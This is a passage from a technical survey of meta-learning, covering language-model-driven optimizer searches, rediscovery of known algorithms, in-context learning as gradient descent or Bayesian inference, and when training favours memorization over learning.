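m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← 0.9s + 0.1 · σ(cos(m, g)/τ)

u = polar(row_norm(m))

α = 1 + 0.3 · σ(rms(m²)/0.1)

a = σ(cos(u/α, g)/0.15)

update = s · a · u/α

Here σ is the sigmoid function, row_norm gives every row of a matrix the same length, and rms is the typical size of the entries. The original also limits the range of α. For each block of the matrix, cos measures how closely two updates agree in direction, from −1 to 1. The factors s and a shrink the update in blocks where it disagrees with the gradient. If the agreement is 0.3 in one block and −0.3 in another, a is 0.88 in the first and 0.12 in the second. If s is 0.8 and 0.5 in those blocks, the first gets 70% of its update and the second gets 6%.

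Dividing by α does very little, although Li and colleagues describe it as damping that prevents excessive updates. Since rms(m²) is never negative, α lies between 1.15 and 1.3. If the entries of m are around 0.1 or smaller, α stays within 1% of 1.15, and dividing by it is almost the same as lowering the learning rate by 13%.

On the final benchmark, each optimizer trained the model for 3,000 steps on 3.15 billion tokens. The loss is in bits per byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

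| Optimizer | Validation loss | Optimizer memory |
|---|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.7984 | 1,913 MB |
| Muon | 0.8029 | 1,906 MB |
| Sophia | 0.8774 | 3,812 MB |
| AdamW | 0.8984 | 3,812 MB |
| Lion | 0.9201 | 1,906 MB |

RS-MR beat Muon by 0.57%. It led at every checkpoint, and the ten best discovered programs all beat Muon, so the advantage is probably real in this setting. But Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the five best programs differ by only 0.00006, so RS-MR's first place among them is close to arbitrary. In an appendix, they credit all ten programs to OpenEvolve, an open-source evolution system, so it is unclear how much the four roles contributed.

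Tuning may explain part of RS-MR's lead. Both gates are below 1, so RS-MR takes shorter steps than Muon at the same learning rate. Candidate programs set their own constants, which allowed the search to tune the step size, and Li and colleagues don't describe any comparable tuning of Muon. AdamW's loss is 12% higher than Muon's, which is a surprisingly wide gap because Muon's lead was small at a similar size when Wen and colleagues retuned both.

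The transfer test is also weak. The benchmark model is about twice as large as the largest model in the search, but it is still a transformer that learns to predict text. Li and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the winner. RS-MR updates only about half of the model's weights, and AdamW updates the rest, including the embeddings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test other architectures, other datasets and longer runs.

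*CliffSearch* (2026), another search of this kind, used Claude models to propose changes. Its four optimizer runs started with Adam, and the system's overall choice was still Adam at the end.

### Rediscovery when the answer is in the training data

Chalmers's genetic algorithm started from random bit strings, which contain no information about the delta rule, so arriving at the rule was evidence of discovery. A language model that writes down the delta rule may be reproducing it from its training data. A formula that differs from the textbook version is not much better evidence of discovery, since the model may be reproducing a variant from a little-known paper.

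Sygkounas and colleagues tried to exclude known answers by forbidding them in the prompt. Their winning programs respect the ban on value functions but break other parts of it. The prompt also forbids imitation learning and cross-entropy methods, yet CG-FPD trains its policy to imitate a planner that uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples near the best candidates. An appendix gives the program's full name as "Cross-Entropy Guided Fractal Plan Distillation". Apparently nothing in the system checked whether a program obeyed the ban. With a typed language like the one in OPTScientist, designers could enforce some bans by removing the forbidden operations from the language.

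Even a perfectly enforced ban on value functions would still allow other known methods, such as planning with a learned model. Sygkounas and colleagues concede that their rules combine existing mechanisms in new ways rather than introduce fundamentally new forms of update.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to remove language models' knowledge of an algorithm before testing whether they could reinvent it. For each of 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for shortest paths, they retrained the models to stop revealing anything about it. They then gave each model a programming problem that required the missing algorithm, with 128 attempts and feedback on failures. Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one of the three models, and these tended to be simple. With step-by-step hints, two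 of the three models recovered all 20.

This method, called unlearning, may leave some knowledge in the model, in which case a recovery is partly recall. The retraining also damages the model. One model's score on a mathematics test fell from 82% to 68% on average, and to 53% and 46% after it had unlearned two of the nine algorithms that no model recovered. Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, but with this much damage it could also be an underestimate.

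Their other experiment avoids the damage by leaving the weights alone and only preventing the models from writing the algorithm's name. This lowered the recovery rate by 23 percentage points on average, which is good evidence that the models had been relying on recall. None of the 20 algorithms is a learning algorithm, but Adam and Q-learning are at least as well documented.

A cleaner control is to test models on problems whose best answers were published after their training data ended. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) used models with training data ending in January 2025 on problems for which AlphaEvolve published better answers months later. The models could not have memorized those answers, though they could have known all the ingredients. This method does not work for old algorithms such as momentum, because current models have all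 seen them. Researchers would have to train a model on text that omits the algorithm and everything derived from it, which Zhao and colleagues consider too expensive.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system that starts from SAC, PPO and DQN and uses a language model to edit their parts, without trying to exclude known answers. Independent searches produced similar mechanisms, such as loss functions that adapt to outliers, and these sometimes helped on other tasks. The paper presents this as evidence of reusable structure. The success on other tasks supports that claim, but the recurrence of similar mechanisms is weaker evidence than it was for Chalmers. His runs started from unrelated random strings, whereas searches that use the same language model share its tendencies and may converge on methods recommended in the literature.

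A convincing claim that a rule is new would need three kinds of evidence. Researchers would have to simplify the rule and compare it with known ones, as Chen and colleagues did when they identified a relative of AdaBelief among their programs. Removing the supposedly new part should make performance worse, even after the constants are retuned. A search of the literature up to the model's training cutoff should find no earlier version. RS-MR lacks the second kind of evidence because Li and colleagues did not test it without its gates, which they describe as "MAGMA-style".

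### Evolution or repeated sampling

Researchers can also ask a language model for many programs without showing it earlier results. If the best of these performs as well as the program found by evolution, selection adds little beyond the model's knowledge.

Gideoni and colleagues compared an evolutionary system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple baselines on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other baseline, which shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six.

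*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that evolving a program uses about six times as many tokens as generating one independently, because the prompt has to include earlier programs. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the same geometry problem. One apparent fivefold advantage arose because the scorer accepted a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. The results depend on the model, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage on three tasks was 30%. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of evolutionary methods can depend on the number of runs. On a task about planning data transfers, the method that came last with one run came first with forty.

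None of these tests involved learning algorithms, which have different compute requirements. Writing a candidate update rule takes one or a few calls to a language model, but scoring it in the search by Sygkounas and colleagues takes 25 training runs. A fair control would therefore use an equal number of independently generated programs. Against that control, evolution's average advantage in the token study was 9% with its main model and 31% with Gemini. Neither Sygkounas and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a control, so how much selection contributed to their results is unknown.

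The designers' choice of what a search can express can matter more than their choice of search method. On one problem, Gideoni and colleagues found that every method improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Something similar may apply to RS-MR. Plain Muon achieves about 95% of RS-MR's lead over AdamW, and Li and colleagues had put Muon's key operation into the search language before the search began.

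## Networks that learn without changing their weights

Apart from AutoRobotics-Zero, whose robot controllers had only a memory, every search described so far was for a part with a fixed role, such as an optimizer that a training loop calls at each step. An outer loop can also produce a learner by training an ordinary network with a memory on many tasks until it learns in context, with no part set aside for learning.

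Cotter and Conwell published *Fixed-weight networks can learn* in 1990, the same year as Chalmers's experiment. In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a recurrent network on a series of related functions. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer for the previous one. After training, it could get better at a new function while its weights stayed constant.

### Reinforcement learning in the activations

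Two groups independently extended this to reinforcement learning in 2016, using much the same method. Duan and colleagues called theirs RL², and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues described theirs in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. A recurrent network acts in an environment, and at each step it receives its previous action and the resulting reward along with any observation. The researchers clear its memory only when they switch to a new environment. A hand-designed method (TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, for Duan and colleagues, and A2C for Wang and colleagues) slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward collected in each environment.

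In RL², the network may get several attempts at the same environment, for example two runs through one maze, and its memory carries over between them. The network gets no direct reward for exploring, but Hoppmann and Scholz explain that exploring helps because what the network finds out early raises its later rewards.

The designers gave the network a memory and a reward input, but no learning step. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, the network performed at chance on their bandit tasks.

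### A two-armed bandit

A bandit problem is a choice between slot machines, or arms, with unknown payoffs. In the simplest experiment by Wang and colleagues, each of two arms pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. A game lasts 100 pulls, and both probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each new game.

After s wins and f losses, the expected payoff of an arm is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Suppose arm A has won five times out of nine, so its expected payoff is 6/11, or about 0.55. Nobody has tried arm B, so its expected payoff is 0.5. With one pull left, A is the better choice. With two pulls left, it is better to try B first:

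- If B pays, its expected payoff rises to 0.67 and the player pulls it again. If it does not, the player returns to A. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.11.
- Starting with A gives 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.58 + 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 1.09.

A good bandit algorithm has to weigh learning about the arms against earning reward now, and the right balance depends on the number of pulls left. Three hand-designed algorithms served as standards for comparison. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm, given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB adds a bonus to the average payoff of arms it has rarely tried. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it. Pulling the arm with the highest score is optimal in an endless game where later rewards count for less.

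Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 games, froze its weights and tested it on 300 new games. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, which the researchers chose using half of the test games and scored on the other half.

Duan and colleagues tested more arms and longer games. The table gives the average total reward in some of their comparisons:

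| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² could match or slightly beat the Gittins index in short games because the index is not exactly optimal there and the researchers had to approximate it. In the hardest setting, RL² achieved only 88% of the index's improvement over random play. To find out why, the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's pulls, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better algorithm than the outer loop had found.

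The same pattern appeared in random environments with ten states and five actions. RL² beat all the hand-designed methods over 10 episodes (156 against 150 for the best of them) but fell behind over 100 episodes (1,914 against 1,974). Duan and colleagues think it did well in short runs because it stopped exploring sooner. In small mazes, RL² took an average of 52 steps to reach the target on the first attempt and 39 on the second, although it sometimes forgot where the target was.

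### Learners fitted to their tasks

Standard bandit algorithms treat the arms as unrelated. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of arms whose probabilities always add up to 1, so every pull gives information about both. These networks did about as well as the Gittins index on such pairs, and better than networks trained on unrelated arms. They did worse when the arms were unrelated.

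Another game had eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the others paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payoff revealed which arm paid 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then the arm that paid 5 four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the first ten arms one by one until one pays 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average. Thompson sampling and UCB cannot use the information from the eleventh arm, because their designers did not anticipate it.

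In a third variant, the payoffs changed during the game, quickly in some games and slowly in others. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple rule from psychology to the network's choices, V ← V + α(r − V), which is the delta rule with a constant input. The best-fitting step size α was larger in the fast-changing games. The weights were frozen, so the network must have inferred the rate of change from its recent rewards. The rule did not fit perfectly, so the network was using a different algorithm.

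The inner learner can also work differently from the method that trained it. A2C does not learn a model of its environment, but in a two-stage task, the network's choices looked like those of a planner that knows which action usually leads where. Wang and colleagues suspect a mechanism simpler than planning produced them. Training was sometimes unreliable. In a visual task that required remembering which of two unfamiliar pictures brought a reward, only 43% of runs with the best design and settings reached the maximum score.

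### Comparing a network with Bayes's rule

For simple tasks, these networks can be compared with a known best answer. Suppose the outer loop trains a network to predict coin flips, and each coin's probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among training sequences that begin with heads, tails, heads, the next flip is heads 60% of the time. A network that minimizes its average prediction error must therefore output 0.6 after those flips. Bayes's rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the same result. If every training coin instead had a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, with each equally likely, the right output would be 0.82. A learner is called Bayes-optimal if it does as well as possible on average over the training tasks.

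Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained networks reach this optimum, using ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits that each lasted 20 steps. The networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal solutions. For each task, ten networks with different starting weights ended up behaving nearly the same way. The gap that Duan and colleagues saw in long games was too small to matter with only two arms and 20 pulls.

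Two systems can give the same answers but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. For the coin, a Bayes-optimal learner needs to store only the number of heads and the number of tails. The researchers trained one small network to translate the recurrent network's memory into these counts and another to translate back. They then checked whether the translated states still led to the right outputs.

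Translating the network's states into those of the Bayes-optimal learner worked very well. Translating in the other direction was less accurate in some tasks, probably because the network stores more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states, and the counts alone don't determine which state it is in.

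A good match between states is weak evidence of a Bayesian mechanism on its own. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks matched about as well, probably because a large random network keeps a trace of all its inputs. The translators were also networks with three hidden layers, so they may have done part of the computation. The evidence for Bayesian behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for a Bayesian mechanism. Mikulik and colleagues add that in more complex tasks, the network may be unable to represent the optimal solution, or training may not find it.

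Bayes-optimal agents are not always desirable. *Beyond Bayes-optimality (2022)* points out that they maximize only the average return, and act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew how uncertain they were. Changing the training procedure made the agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Transformers have no recurrent memory, but they can look back at all the earlier items in a sequence. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows how looking back in this way could amount to gradient descent.

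Suppose that a sequence contains examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) from an unknown linear function, followed by a query x_q. The loss of a linear model with weights w, and its gradient, are

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

One step of size α from w = 0 gives

w₁ = α Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the query is

w₁·x_q = α Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

In an attention layer, each item in the sequence has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer compares the query q with every key and adds up the values in proportion to the matches. Standard transformers first pass the matches through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention omits this step and computes

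output = c Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q)

where c is a constant. If kᵢ = xᵢ, vᵢ = yᵢ, q = x_q and c = α, the two expressions are identical. The layer produces the prediction of a model trained for one step without ever storing w₁.

The actual construction uses vᵢ = −yᵢ and reverses the sign of the final answer. This allows the same layer to update the examples too. Each yⱼ becomes yⱼ − w₁·xⱼ, the error that remains after the first step, and the next layer uses these errors to take a second step. The table shows two such layers with α = 0.1 on the first line-fitting task, with the query x = 3:

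| Item | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, x = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second example, x = 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Query, x = 3 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |

Reversing the sign gives predictions of 3 and 4.5, which correspond to w = 1 and w = 1.5, the values gradient descent reached in that task. With the points (1, 3) and (3, 9), the first layer already predicts 9, the right answer.

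### What training finds

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random linear functions of ten inputs, with ten examples each. The trained layer had the same error as one gradient step with the best fixed step size, and made nearly the same predictions. After a correction for scale, its weights also matched the construction, and a layer that used the average of the two sets of weights did equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, the errors of the trained layer and the gradient step grew in the same way.

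Few inner learners have been matched to a known algorithm this closely, but the architecture allowed few alternatives. Such a layer can usefully compute only a sum of the yᵢ, each multiplied by a fixed comparison between xᵢ and x_q. No input is special in these tasks, so the best comparison treats all ten alike, which makes the sum a gradient step. Training only had to find the step size, as in the first line-fitting example.

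Deeper models had more freedom and did better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could describe them with a variant, GD++, that also transforms the inputs at each layer:

xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

GD++ shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. This makes the loss curve more evenly across directions, so that one step size suits them all. For a model with five different layers, GD++ still matched the model's predictions, but averaging the weights no longer worked. The match was looser with softmax attention. When each x and y came as separate items, a two-layer model first had to combine them and then took only one gradient step.

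The researchers call these transformers mesa-optimizers, in the narrow sense introduced earlier. They suggest that language models learn from examples in similar ways, but expect their results to explain only a limited part of the process.

### Do language models do the same?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubt that these results carry over to language models. Von Oswald and colleagues trained and tested their models on sequences of examples from the same kind of task. Language models instead learn to predict the next word of ordinary text. Some weights implement gradient descent, but this training may not find them.

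One of their arguments is that the construction needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, while those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, have far fewer zeros. This is weak evidence because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices matter, and many different matrices have the same product.

Reordering the examples is a better test of whether a model is doing gradient descent. A gradient step that uses all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. When Shen and colleagues reordered eight news classification examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt, its predictions changed, and they changed more than when the researchers trained the model on the examples one at a time in different orders. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, although a model could still use something like it as part of a more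 complicated process.

Shen and colleagues also compared prompting LLaMA-7B with examples to fine-tuning it on the same examples. They used one to eight examples from each of four datasets and looked at the model's ten most likely next words. These words were more alike between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between either prompt and the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, about what prompting achieved with far fewer. Shen and colleagues suggest that prompting works partly by helping the model recognize a task it can already do, rather than learn the task from the examples.

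These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are less informative about von Oswald's hypothesis that a small model inside the activations does the learning. Shen and colleagues tested this hypothesis by fine-tuning only the value weights of a single layer, and the results still differed from prompting. They acknowledge that they could not search all the other possible parts of the model, and they offer no alternative mechanism.

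### Rival accounts

Another explanation is that language models do something like Bayesian inference. According to Shen and colleagues, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a model uses the examples to infer which task implicit in its training text it is facing. This resembles the result of Mikulik and colleagues and fits the idea that prompts help a model recognize a task. It is also compatible with gradient descent, because describing the best answer does not specify how the network computes it.

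Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm can depend on the model's size. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of that work, small transformers behaved like gradient descent on linear regression, while larger ones behaved like least squares, which computes the best fit directly. Von Oswald and colleagues instead attribute the better results of larger models to gradient descent with transformed inputs. Gradient descent and least squares can be hard to tell apart, since gradient descent with enough steps also reaches the least-squares answer.

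Speed can distinguish gradient descent from second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss. In the line-fitting task, 1/16 of the error remains after four steps of gradient descent with α = 0.1. A second-order method can square the error at each step, which would reduce an error of 1/2 to about 1/65,000 in four steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use such a method rather than gradient descent. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because GD++ also corrects for curvature. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) takes a position in between, since preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix that rescales its directions.

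Most of this work concerns linear regression, and much of it uses linear attention. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify examples by kernel gradient descent. A kernel K(xᵢ, x_q) is a measure of similarity that replaces the product xᵢ·x_q in the equations above, so a gradient step from zero predicts α Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x_q). With a suitable kernel, this formula can fit curves as well as straight lines. Softmax attention computes something close to this formula because it weights each example by an exponential function of its match with the query.

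## When selection favours a fixed solution over learning

An outer loop keeps whatever scores well, which may be a solution that stores the answers instead of learning them. This happened when AutoML-Zero searched on a single teacher network and when Chalmers evolved rules on a single task. Stored answers work immediately, but they take up space for each task and fail on new tasks. A learning procedure covers many tasks in the same space, but it makes mistakes while it gathers data. Several groups have varied these factors in controlled experiments and recorded which solution training produced.

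### When exploring pays

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) study a problem simple enough for them to calculate the best strategy. An agent gets T pulls on a two-armed bandit per lifetime. One arm always pays 0. The other, risky arm pays μ on average, and μ is fixed within each lifetime. Across lifetimes, μ has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p, so the risky arm is usually the worse choice. Single payments vary around μ with a standard deviation of σ_l. Tasks differ more when σ_p is large, and a large σ_l means that the agent needs many pulls to estimate μ.

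The agent can play the safe arm throughout and earn 0. Or it can pull the risky arm n times, estimate μ, and spend the other T − n pulls on whichever arm looks better. Exploring costs 1 per pull on average, so the expected total is

V(n) = −n + (T − n) · G

Here G is the average gain per later pull. It counts the estimate of μ when that is positive and zero when it is negative, because the agent then returns to the safe arm. With bell-shaped distributions,

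G = s · φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s), with s = σ_p² / √(σ_p² + σ_l²/n)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The number s measures how far n pulls typically move the estimate from its starting value of −1.

Take σ_p = σ_l = 1 and n = 2. Then s is 0.82 and G is 0.0435. In a lifetime of 100 pulls, the remaining 98 bring in 4.27 and the exploration costs 2, which leaves 2.27. In a lifetime of 10 pulls, the remaining 8 bring in only 0.35, so exploring loses money. The table gives the best choice in this case and in some others:

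| σ_p (how much tasks differ) | σ_l (noise) | Lifetime | Best number of exploratory pulls | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2,000 | about 50 | about 35 |

When σ_p is 0.5, the tasks are too similar for learning to help. Even an agent that already knew μ would gain only 0.42 over 100 pulls, less than the reward it would expect to lose on one exploratory pull. When σ_l is 5 and the lifetime is 100, knowing μ would be worth 8.3, but the rewards are too noisy for the agent to learn μ in time. A fixed choice can therefore be best even when knowing μ would be valuable, if the agent cannot learn it quickly enough.

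### Two kinds of network from one set-up

Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on this problem, using the method of RL², for many combinations of σ_p, σ_l and lifetime. To measure exploration, they tested the networks on bandits whose risky arm had a mean reward of −1 and counted how often each network pulled it. The networks fell into the two regimes the calculation predicts. Some explored and then settled on an arm, while others always played the safe arm. Longer lifetimes enlarged the region in which networks learned.

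The two strategies earn about the same near the boundary between the regimes. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks at a point near the boundary where learning was slightly better, varying only the random start. Some never tried the risky arm, and the others learned to explore. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. Whether an inner learner appears near the boundary therefore depends on the random start.

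A second experiment used a small maze with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one was in one of 5 places and the largest was in one of 11. Agents trained with short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small reward. Those trained with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward and eventually for the large one. Agents did worse when their test lifetime differed from their training lifetime, and those trained with short lifetimes did not start exploring when they had more time.

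### Tasks that a network can recognize on sight

In the bandit, the fixed choice was best. A fixed solution can also do best on the training tasks but fail on new ones. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that has to tell how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard orientation. A few labelled pictures of a new object would reveal its standard orientation. But if there are only 50 training objects, the network can memorize the standard orientation of each, recognize the object and ignore the labelled pictures.

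Yin and colleagues call tasks mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all. In image classification, researchers usually make tasks mutually exclusive by renumbering the classes at random for each task. If cats are class 3 in one task and class 1 in another, a model can learn the right number only from the task's own examples. The team removed this safeguard by keeping each class's number the same in every task.

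MAML's outer loop chooses the starting weights from which gradient descent then learns each task in a few steps. In one test on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, MAML had to tell 20 new characters apart after seeing one example of each. It got 7.8% right, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its starting weights already solved the training tasks, which left almost nothing for gradient descent to improve. Running a built-in learning step on every task therefore does not guarantee that the resulting model can learn new ones.

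The remedy was a penalty on information in the weights that do not take part in adaptation:

loss = prediction loss + β · KL(q(θ) ‖ N(0, I))

Training adds random noise to each of these weights θ, which gives a distribution q(θ). The KL divergence penalty measures how far q(θ) is from a standard normal distribution. Memorizing answers requires precise weights, which incur a large penalty, and using the examples instead lowers it.

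| Test on new tasks | MAML | MAML with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 characters, one example each | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| 20 characters, five examples each | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| 5 classes of photographs, one example each | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| Orientation of objects (error, lower is better) | 5.39 | 2.26 |

Choosing the most similar example gets 41.1% on photographs, which makes the gain there less impressive. The orientation experiment is more informative about selection. Training ended in one of two kinds of solution, and the kind that memorized had lower training error, so an outer loop that compares candidates on the training tasks would wrongly choose it.

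### More tasks than a network can store

Another way to discourage memorizing is to add tasks. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images by multiplying them by a different random matrix and renumbered the ten classes. A transformer received 100 scrambled images in a row and predicted each one's label after seeing the labels of the earlier images.

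Its behaviour went through three phases as the number of tasks grew:

- With few tasks, it was accurate from the first image and did not improve, because it had memorized the tasks.
- With more tasks, it improved along the sequence, but only on tasks from its training. It used the early images to work out which known task it was facing.
- With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new scramblings and on pictures of clothing.

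In the middle phase, the network is an inner learner only in a limited sense, like the robot controller that may just recognize familiar leg failures.

The last transition was abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer from 32 random starts for each number of tasks, and the final losses fell into two clusters with little in between. With around 6,000 tasks, some runs found the general solution, and with more, all of them did. Lange and Sprekeler saw the same split between runs near their boundary.

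The learned procedure was quite general. After 99 examples, a transformer meta-trained only on digits reached 62% accuracy on images of clothing, compared with 51% for ordinary gradient descent. On colour photographs it reached 19%, compared with 15% for gradient descent and 10% for chance. These short sequences suit the transformer because it was trained on sequences of the same length.

More tasks also made the learner harder to find. With 65,536 tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. This plateau grew longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches, and some runs had not left it when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Keeping the same class numbers in part of each batch gave the network something easy to memorize first, and the plateau disappeared.

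### A threshold in linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a problem whose memorizing and general solutions they could both calculate. Each task is a linear function of eight inputs with its own weight vector, and the transformer receives up to 16 noisy examples. The training set contains M such vectors, w₁ to w_M.

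The memorizing solution assumes that the new task is one of the M known ones. It averages the known vectors according to how well each fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The general solution is ridge regression, which fits a line directly while pulling the weights slightly towards zero. With a single input it is

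ŵ = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ / (Σⱼ xⱼ² + σ²)

Suppose σ² is 0.25 and the training set contained only two lines, with slopes 2 and 3. The two solutions then give these slopes:

| Examples | True slope | Memorizing solution | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) and (2, 6) | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| (1, 5) and (2, 10) | 5 | 3.00 | 4.76 |

The memorizing solution does better on a known line but can never predict a slope above 3. It always has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so the outer loop's objective favours it.

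With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing solution. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training on more examples of the same tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra examples made the network more like the memorizing solution. With 32,768 or more, they made it more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

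The threshold roughly doubled when the number of inputs doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 inputs to 2¹⁶ for 32. This is slow growth compared with the number of tasks needed to cover the space of all possible tasks, which rises exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Chalmers's far less flexible rules needed only about ten tasks.

### In-context learning that fades

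A network that has begun to learn in context can lose that ability with further training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label an Omniglot character after seeing eight labelled ones. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also succeed by memorizing the labels.

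To find out which method a network used, Singh and colleagues randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each test sequence. Only copying labels from the sequence works on this test, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose early in training and later faded, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study of the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps and missed the decline, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most experiments for 50 million.

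They also looked for factors that speed up or delay the loss:

- With more characters, in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly.
- Deeper networks did no better. Networks with wider embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each item, kept the ability for longer.
- When some characters were much more common than others, as words are in language, the peak came later and the decline was slower. With extreme skew, in-context learning never appeared.
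- A penalty on large weights stopped the fading for as long as the researchers trained, unless the penalty was too strong.

Applying the penalty only to the attention layers did not help, but applying it to the other layers did. This suggests that the memorized labels are stored outside attention and that the two methods compete for space. Singh and colleagues also suspect that attention never matches two characters perfectly, so a memorized label can always reduce the loss a little further. They tested small networks, mostly on images. They point out that language has both the variety and the skew that delay fading, which may be why nobody had reported fading in large language models.

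### Predicting which solution wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned these trade-offs into a formula. They treat a transformer's prediction as a blend of the memorizing and the general solution. The share of the memorizing one is the sigmoid of

η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK^β

where N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is on the training tasks. The term ΔK^β measures how much more complex that solution is, which the researchers estimated by compressing its code and data. The constants α, β and γ depend on the network and the problem.

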